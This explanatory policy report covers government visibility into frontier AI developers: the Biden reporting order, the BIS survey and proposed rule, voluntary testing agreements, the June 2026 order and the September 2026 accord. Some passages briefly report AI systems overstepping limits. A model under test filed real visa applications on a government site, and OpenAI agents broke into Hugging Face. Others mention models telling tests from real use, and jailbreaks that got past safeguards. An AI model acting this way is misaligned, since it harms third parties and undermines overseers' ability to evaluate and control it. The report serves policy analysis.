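# What frontier AI developers can withhold from governments without mandatory reporting

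## What do governments want to know about frontier AI developers, and how can they learn it?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each developer knows which models it has, how it trained them, what they can do and what has gone wrong with them, but outsiders cannot easily find this out. Governments want some of this information because a model that is good at biology or programming may help someone make a weapon or break into a power company's network. They also want it because their armed forces and ministries hope to use the same models.

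How much a developer must tell a government varies by jurisdiction and has changed over time. In the United States, home to most of these companies, Congress has passed no general law requiring them to report on their models. In October 2023, President Biden ordered his administration to require reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial support for national defense that also lets the government collect information from companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, the federal government has relied mostly on what companies agree to share, while California and the European Union, among others, have made some reporting mandatory.

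Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear weapons, as Egan, Michaels and Withers note in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In AI, by contrast, the private sector owns almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States, and a handful of companies employ most of the people who understand the most advanced systems. An official who wants to know about a frontier model therefore usually has to get the information from the company that made it.

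### From training run to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. The developer first collects and cleans a very large body of text, images and other data. The model then learns from that data in a computation called the training run. The most demanding part of the run, pre-training, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations in it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer has to plan such a run and so knows about it well ahead, and a government that also knew would have time to prepare.

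The fullest statement of what the US government wanted to learn at this stage is a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that runs industrial surveys and export controls. The notice gave industrial reasons first. Makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were building AI into their products, so BIS wanted to count the companies that were training large models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so. It also wanted to know how reliable the models were and how well the companies guarded them against attack. Misuse by hostile states and non-state groups came last, though it dominates public debate.

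Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so stealing the weights amounts to stealing the model. BIS therefore proposed to ask who owned and possessed the weights and how they were protected. The weights do not show how the developer produced them. An undisclosed method of training or design that gives more capability for the same computation is an algorithmic secret. It can also be a trade secret, which is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Algorithmic secrets matter to a government because an official who knows only how much computation went into a model may badly underestimate what it can do.

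After pre-training, the developer refines the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers, and tests it along the way. A red-team test is a structured attempt to find a model's dangerous capabilities or flaws. BIS wanted the results of such tests on several dangers, including whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities or replicate itself. Test results are the most direct evidence of what an unreleased model can do, but they can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous capability, and a government that receives only the developer's scores would miss it too.

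Testing can also cause incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the company discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department in October. The department processed none of the applications. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents, but each state's law defines that term, and many mishaps may fall outside the definition. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer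 and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

A developer can use a working model without releasing it. Anthropic, for example, described its Mythos model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. Some writers define the term more narrowly. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, limit it to systems that only the developer can use, while Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, also include models that are on sale if the developer uses them for sensitive tasks such as AI research. The broader sense fits the facts better, since companies keep using their models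 after they go on sale.

Outsiders also see least of how companies use their models internally. Customers use released models, and researchers and journalists probe them. None of these groups can reach a model used only inside the company, and Kwon and Casper observe that information about it then comes out only when the company chooses. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. Internal use can also be riskier, because employees often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, and a model may be able to read the company's code or start new training runs. According to Charnock and colleagues, an outsider would want to know how long the model works without a human steering it (seconds, hours or days), what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and who in the company has access.

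In the last step, release, the developer gives customers access through a website or a programming interface, or lets anyone download the weights. From then on, a government can try the model like any other user, but it still cannot see how the developer trained the model or what the earlier tests found.

### Three ways to learn from a company

Voluntary access is information or model access that a developer gives a government without a legal duty to do so. Most of it goes to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body that tests AI models under agreements with developers, and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests and researches advanced AI for the British government. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave both bodies access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests and answers.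 The government testers found ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a government certain things, whether or not anyone has asked. BIS was to receive the reports under the 2023 order. Its European counterpart is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. A duty applies only to what the law defines as reportable. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI notified the EU authorities. California officials said the same event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

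Compulsory process is a legally enforceable demand for information from a particular party, such as a subpoena. One statute can support both a standing duty to report and a single demand. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A reporting duty requires the company to come forward, but an official who issues a subpoena must already know whom to ask and roughly what about.

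Governments also learn about developers from employees who talk and from the news. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November, drew on more than two dozen sources. But leaks depend on someone being willing to take a risk, and they rarely include test results.

### One finished, unreleased model

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, and its testers find that the model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The company uses the model to work on its own code, does not plan to release it before autumn, and announces nothing.

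With voluntary access, the developer decides what the government learns and when. It could share nothing, or it could share a great deal, since an evaluator may learn more from a few weeks of hands-on testing than from any written report. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government early access to a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The model in the example might well qualify, but the developer would be free not to share it. Egan and colleagues predict that voluntary sharing will become less adequate over time, as companies come to lose more by being open. The more a model is worth, the more its developer loses if details about it reach a competitor.

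What governments learn from a reporting duty depends on what triggers it. The 2023 order applied to dual-use foundation models, its term for large general models that could pose serious security risks, and under the rule that BIS proposed to implement it, the trigger was the size of the training run. Under a duty of that kind, officials would have learned about the model before March, while it was still a plan, and would later have received the test results. If the law required a report only at release, they would hear nothing until the autumn, and if it covered only incidents, they would hear nothing unless something went wrong.

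A subpoena could obtain the most information, possibly including test results, internal messages about them and sworn testimony from the people who ran the tests. But officials won't subpoena records about a model they have never heard of. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. They find the same weakness in a 2025 bill in Congress that would let regulators request code, data and weights, because the regulators would first have to know which company to investigate. Subpoenas and similar powers therefore tend to be useful after a leak, an accident or a routine report has given officials something to ask about. Even a report with little detail can be valuable if it prompts those questions.

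*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that without such visibility a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. But in the best-known recent cases, Anthropic published test results for Mythos before releasing it, and Google announced in September 2026 that it was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, as AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Because outsiders know about these models from the companies' own disclosures, these cases are poor evidence about models whose developers disclosed nothing.

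### Silence and lying

Withholding information here means staying silent when no law requires the developer to speak. It does not include lying. In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency about a matter within its jurisdiction, even in a conversation that the agency had no power to demand. If a CAISI official asks whether a company has a stronger model than the one on sale, the company may generally decline to answer, but it may not falsely say no.

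A company that keeps a model from ordinary users, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon, can give a government full access to it or none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but adds that these limits make it harder for policymakers to study the models.

### Timeline

- **30 October 2023:** President Biden orders the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of dual-use foundation models.
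- **26 January 2024:** BIS sends a mandatory survey to the companies it has identified as developing or planning such models.
- **11 September 2024:** BIS publishes a proposed rule for regular reporting.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes the 2023 order.
- **January 2026:** California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, takes effect.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs the order on voluntary access to covered frontier models.
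- **29 September 2026:** The White House unveils an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).
- **9 October 2026:** The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, tells AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately.

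## What did the United States require developers to report from 2023 to 2025?

Most of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, gave instructions to federal agencies, but section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from private companies, starting within 90 days. A president needs authority from Congress to impose a duty like that, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department carried out one mandatory survey and proposed a permanent reporting rule, which never took effect.

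### Who had to report, and what

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) placed its main reporting duty on companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one. To meet the definition, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous requests.

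These companies had to tell the government about three things "on an ongoing basis":

- their current and planned work on training such models, and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to improve on them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, a company had to report the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted" on a short list of dangers, such as biological weapons and self-replication. A developer that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons therefore had no such result to report.

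Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (a set of linked machines that can work together on one training run) had a separate duty to report that it existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. This duty also covered cloud companies that trained no models of their own, which gave officials a second way to find out where a very large training run could take place.

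The order left Commerce to decide how large a model or cluster had to be to require reporting, and set interim thresholds that applied until Commerce did so. BIS later proposed keeping some of those thresholds and changing others.

| | Interim threshold in the 2023 order | BIS's proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Models that learn mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same, through a separate survey |
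| Computing clusters | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, with links faster than 300 gigabits per second and no single-site condition |

A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second would take about eleven and a half days at that speed to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their maximum, and at a third of it the same run would take about five weeks. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. At its maximum speed, the same cluster could reach that threshold in about 17 minutes.

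A threshold based on computation is easy to apply because a developer can work out the size of a training run before starting it, whereas it can't know in advance what the model will be able to do. As late as September 2024, BIS believed that the general threshold exceeded the computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use", so the duty applied mostly to models that companies were planning or had just begun to train.

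Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose a rule that would make cloud companies report when foreign customers trained large models on the companies' machines. That part relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and did not concern what American developers had to report about their own models.

### The power to demand information

Biden's authority for the reports came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, 50 U.S.C. § 4555). It lets the president require reports from "any person", make companies keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony, as far as he thinks "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress amended the section to clarify that this power includes collecting information for studies of how well American industry can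 support the national defense.

An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS regularly uses it to survey whole industries about their staff, finances, supply chains and research. In one survey, it sought to learn how much American industries relied on older types of chips made by Chinese companies. The AI reporting was unusual because Biden wanted it to continue indefinitely.

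The Act requires officials, before using the power, to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. A person who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but its executives would take the prospect of prison seriously. A court can order anyone who ignores a subpoena to comply, and can punish them for contempt if they still refuse.

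Section 705 also bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that a company submits and asks to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. BIS promised to treat everything it received under its proposed AI rule as confidential.

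The government could still use the information it kept confidential. *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024), a client memo from the law firm Skadden, warned that the information could inform future export controls on AI models. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, noted that the reports might also lead to government funding for the development of such models.

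### The January 2024 survey

BIS sent out its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The same day at Stanford University, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that companies would have to "share with us every time they train a new large language model", and to share their safety data. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, recorded her remarks in its public tracker of how agencies carried out the order. On 29 January, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that developers "now must share this information".

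Commerce probably surveyed the industry once, in early 2024, and never began the standing duty that both statements seem to describe as already in force. In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), a September press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the survey a pilot. It also proposed that companies that had completed the survey start reporting any changes each quarter, a rule it would have had little need for if the survey already required them to do so.

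Little else about the survey is public. In mid-2024, Stanford HAI still rated the reporting requirement "in progress", partly because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply. The White House had already called the requirement complete.

The Commerce Department published the most informative official statement on the results in October 2024. *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reports that companies had notified the department of red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters, but it gives no names, numbers or test scores. The list of recipients and their answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether every company replied, or whether Commerce learned anything that the companies had not already published or shared voluntarily.

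The test results may also have been hard to compare. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that, when the reporting began, companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not have to follow a common standard, because NIST had not yet written one. Two developers could both have told Commerce that their models gave little help with biological weapons, even if one had run much harder tests than the other.

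### The rule that BIS proposed

The notice that BIS published in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 would have made the survey quarterly. Companies would have emailed BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any training run or cluster above the thresholds from the past quarter or planned for the next six months.

A developer that planned in April to start a very large training run in September would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the developer would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to fix incomplete answers and 7 days to reply to requests for clarification, though it could have asked for more time. Officials could have had a full set of answers by June, about three months before the run began. After reporting a run or cluster, a company would also have had to keep writing to BIS for the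 next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

The questions would have covered the three subjects in Biden's order and a fourth, "other information" about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities and risks that raised national security concerns. BIS presented this fourth subject as one of the order's requirements, but the order lists only three. The addition would have let BIS ask about almost anything that seemed relevant to national security.

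The rule covered every American citizen, every organisation formed under American law, and anyone located in the United States, including universities and non-profit research centers, but they had to report only if they exceeded its thresholds. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies did, all of them well-resourced technology companies. That range is strangely wide for an agency that had surveyed the leading developers less than eight months earlier. BIS may have been trying not to reveal what it had learned, or it may have been unsure which companies would carry out their plans.

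BIS estimated that the paperwork would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time per quarter. The risk that someone would steal the information from the government might have been a greater burden for developers. BIS acknowledged that the data would be "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it.

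Comments were due by 11 October 2024. Egan, Simon and their colleagues at Skadden noted that the proposal contained no timetable, but expected BIS to move quickly. BIS had not finished the rule when Biden left office in January 2025.

### Was this a proper use of the Act?

Critics soon argued that Biden had stretched a law about industrial production into one about regulating technology. In February 2024, the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to Raimondo to object. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) records discussion of their letter at a hearing the following month. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said the letter argued that Congress had empowered the government to promote and prioritise production, not to "gatekeep and regulate emerging technologies". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think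 tank, quoted the letter's complaint that the order was "not about encouraging the production of anything".

Mace also objected that the reporting had no natural end point, because the Act gives the president extraordinary powers for wars and emergencies, which end, while AI is here to stay. She cited a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that a government record of the country's AI computing clusters would be a target list for foreign hackers. The confidentiality rule in section 705 does little to reduce that risk, since it applies to officials who disclose information, not to intruders.

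Section 4.2 required companies to report but gave Commerce no power to approve, delay or stop a model, so "gatekeeping" overstates what Biden ordered. Critics could still point to officials who talked as if models needed approval. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before release, and that "companies need to meet that bar".

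Mehra (2025) made a more detailed legal case against the order in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Mehra, a law student at Yale, conceded that the broad wording of section 705 could plausibly support disclosure requirements. But the president may demand only what he needs to administer the Act, and in Mehra's view the Act exists to secure the supply of critical goods. Presidents had used it to expand mining during the Korean War and to obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, but AI was in no such shortage. Mehra also thought courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress gave the executive a power of great economic or political significance unless it did so clearly.

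The government's fullest reply is in the September notice, where BIS tied the reports to the Act's concern with whether American industry can supply what the national defense needs. If defense manufacturers depended on AI, BIS argued, officials had to know whether to encourage companies to develop more models. BIS extended the argument to safety, because the armed forces cannot rely on a product that contains a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can disable. On this view, test results and security measures are facts about industrial capacity.

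The argument works well for counting developers and clusters, as an industry study normally does, and it also works for reliability and security. It is more strained for tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, since the results have little bearing on whether the model would be useful in an aircraft. BIS argued in response that the defense industry had to prepare for enemies who might use such models, and that the government needed the results to decide whether to invest in countermeasures. Reasoning that loose could let the government use the Act to collect information about almost any dangerous technology.

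Mehra's case also has a weak point. The brief ties the reporting duty to aims that have little to do with defense, such as labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination and job losses, but those aims come from the order's opening sections, which set out Biden's AI policy as a whole. Section 4.2 gave a narrower purpose, the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. Section 705 also doesn't require a shortage before the government can study an industry.

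The single survey was probably lawful, because it closely resembled the industry studies that Congress had expressly allowed. An indefinite system of quarterly reports would have been easier to challenge. No court ever decided the matter. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the proposed rule but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly.

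### Revocation

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Commerce no longer had instructions to collect the reports, although section 705 did not change.

Three days later Trump signed a new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI, and to grant companies every available exemption until they had done so. Commerce therefore had to look for a way to excuse developers from any obligation that the 2024 survey might have left in place.

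BIS never issued a final version of its rule, and because a proposed rule is not binding, no developer ever had to send BIS a quarterly report. It is less clear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal. The *Regulatory Reform Report*, a federal list of the regulatory and deregulatory actions that agencies completed in the 2025 fiscal year, has nine entries for the Commerce Department, and the AI proposal is not among them. This suggests that BIS took no further action on the proposal, but the evidence is weak, because the list covers a single year and may omit proposals that an agency dropped before they became law.

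## What does a government see when access is voluntary?

After the reporting duty ended in January 2025, the federal government's one regular way to examine unreleased models was through voluntary testing agreements. The US AI Safety Institute, a small office inside NIST, had signed these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Because the agreements were voluntary, the revocation of Biden's order did not end them. The Trump administration renamed the office CAISI in June 2025 and later signed agreements with more companies.

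### The testing agreements

The 2024 agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. It published its first results that November, after it and its British counterpart jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Results for OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The testers gave the models problems in biology, hacking and software development, and they tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) on the Anthropic model. Most of the jailbreaks worked against the safeguards that the Americans tested.

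Tests like these can show what a model does when a skilled person questions it, gives it tools and tries to trick it. They show much less about how the developer trained it, and nothing about a stronger model that the developer has not offered. Safeguards also limit the tests, because a tester can't tell whether a model that refuses a question about a dangerous virus could have answered it. A developer can solve this by supplying a version with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes giving the UK AI Security Institute such versions, along with unpublished details of how the safeguards worked. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced giving CAISI its weights or its training methods.

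In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their new models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) links the agreements to alarm in Washington over the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find and exploit software weaknesses. According to the article, officials would not block releases, but their reviews could influence how and when a model came out. The article gives no minimum period of access and does not mention weights, training details or versions without safeguards.

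Under all five agreements, the developer in effect chooses which model to share, because CAISI has no power to demand one and may not know which models a company has. A company that withheld a model would face no legal penalty.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 had a narrower subject than Biden's. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well a model can attack computer systems, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying and protects military networks, makes the decision after consulting other officials, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in the Skadden client memo *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier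 Model Security*.

The process starts with the developer. According to *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the law firm WilmerHale, the order invites companies to work with the government to find out whether a model under development qualifies. Because the threshold is secret, a developer that is unsure about its model has to ask, which reveals that the model exists. A developer that would rather not know whether its model qualifies can choose not to ask.

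If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. This period depends on the release date, regardless of when the developer finished the model. A company that finished a model in March and planned to release it in September could use it internally until August before showing it to any official, and still participate fully in the program.

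The time limit resulted from lobbying. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reported that David Sacks, a former White House official who still advises Trump, won a shorter testing window and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. Trump had cancelled a stricter version of the order more than a week earlier, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness.

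The order requires the government to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, but does not specify what the developer must hand over. WilmerHale expected companies to negotiate over model weights, trade secrets and who would receive access. Who receives access could be the hardest to settle. The order also provides for early access by "trusted partners", chosen with the government, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks, and a developer might trust a rural hospital less than the NSA to guard a valuable model.

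The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the order could not lawfully have created such a requirement, because that would need authority from a statute and the order invokes none.

### Was the framework finished?

CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that on 3 August, two days after the deadline, a White House official said the framework was final but gave no details. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the White House chose not to publish the framework itself, which is unclassified.

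More than ten companies met officials on 4 August to go through the framework. 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. The White House may therefore have called the framework final a little early. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or who has access to it.

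One part of the framework did leak. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to models whose weights anyone can download. These models are less capable than the best closed ones, which may be why officials left them out. But testing before release matters more for them in one respect, because a developer can't recall weights people have already copied.

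ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by 28 organisations, asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. They accepted that some portions might have to stay secret, but warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could favour those companies' models and leave Congress to write AI law without having seen the framework. Because it is secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether it calls for access to versions without safeguards, or for anything beyond sending a model questions.

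### Can a company really refuse?

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June order. Nobody had yet refused anything under it, and Levi and colleagues found no penalty for refusing. But they warned that companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources, or becoming a trusted partner for other companies' models.

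Events that month made refusal look riskier. In mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take two models offline. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI added that such vetting should not become the long-term norm.

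Several critics concluded that the program was voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it a de facto system of preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reached the same conclusion. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that once the White House decides a model threatens national security, its developer cannot realistically refuse.

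The critics are largely right about release. A developer that wants to sell a powerful model needs the government's goodwill, and officials have shown they can delay or limit a launch. They have less leverage over information. They pressured Anthropic and OpenAI over models they already knew about. If a company uses a model only internally and has told nobody about it, officials have no launch to delay and no reason to ask about the model.

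### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, to work with an independent external auditor to check whether the controls worked, and to have a board committee review the auditor's reports. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it might make sense to turn the steps into law over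 time.

The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. Each company agreed that by 31 December it would form a safety-monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

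These promises could make companies safer, and an auditor with good access might learn more than CAISI does. But the auditors' reports go to the company's directors, and neither the Associated Press nor Stan mentions a copy for the government. Officials can learn from the accord which safety procedures a company has promised to adopt, but not which models it has.

| | Who chooses the model? | When does access begin? | What comes with it? | What follows a refusal? |
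|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 agreements (OpenAI, Anthropic) | The developer, from its major new models | Before release, with no public minimum | Testing of the model and sometimes of its safeguards | No legal penalty |
| May 2026 agreements (Google, Microsoft, xAI) | The developer | Before release, with no public minimum | Evaluation of the model; other terms are not public | No legal penalty |
| June 2026 order | The developer submits a model and the NSA director decides whether it is covered | Up to 30 days before wider release | Access to the model; weights and trade secrets are open to negotiation | No penalty in the order, but possible loss of contracts and goodwill |
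| September 2026 accord | Nobody, since it gives the government no model | Never | Promises of internal controls, auditors and board review | Political embarrassment |

### The British institute's place in the queue

A government can also lose voluntary access because of another government's request. In September 2026, the United States asked developers to let it test new models before the UK AI Security Institute does. Less than two years earlier, the two countries' institutes had jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

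The British had no legal right to their place in the testing order. Levi and colleagues describe the British institute's testing before release as more firmly established than the American program, but it too depends on developers' consent. Going second could leave the British no time to test before release. If a developer can allow 30 days before a launch and the Americans use all of them, the British get the model when everyone else does. Conner also listed as an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

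A company could withdraw access from the United States just as easily. It might do so after a change of management, after a quarrel with the administration, or because a rival was about to release a better model and the company no longer had 30 days to spare.

### How well have companies kept their promises?

The best evidence concerns the voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what the models could do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

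OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

Because the study used public information, a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it scored zero, the same as a company with no protection. Companies have good reasons to keep such details secret, since thieves could use them. The low scores are therefore strong evidence that outsiders could not check whether companies had kept their promises, but weak evidence that companies had broken them. A government could have asked for the details privately, but the commitments did not oblige a company to answer.

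*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies have also become less open. It scores major developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The questions became harder, which may explain some of the drop. The index measures what companies tell the public, and they may have told governments more.

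Egan and colleagues describe a promise that Google kept late. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google agreed to report publicly on what its models could do and on how outside groups, including governments, had helped assess their risks. After releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it took three weeks to publish a brief summary of the model and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. Sixty British parliamentarians were among those who protested. The delay embarrassed Google but had no other consequences for the company, and customers had been using the model for weeks by the time the evaluation appeared.

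Egan and colleagues expect such lapses to become more common because the promises are becoming more expensive to keep. When companies first promised precautions against dangerous capabilities, those capabilities were hypothetical. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had to add stronger safeguards against biological misuse to their latest models, and future models may need costlier safeguards or a delayed launch. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, also makes lapses more likely. Egan and colleagues recommend that officials prepare a plan for mandatory sharing and testing in case voluntary sharing proves inadequate, but they do not propose replacing it immediately.

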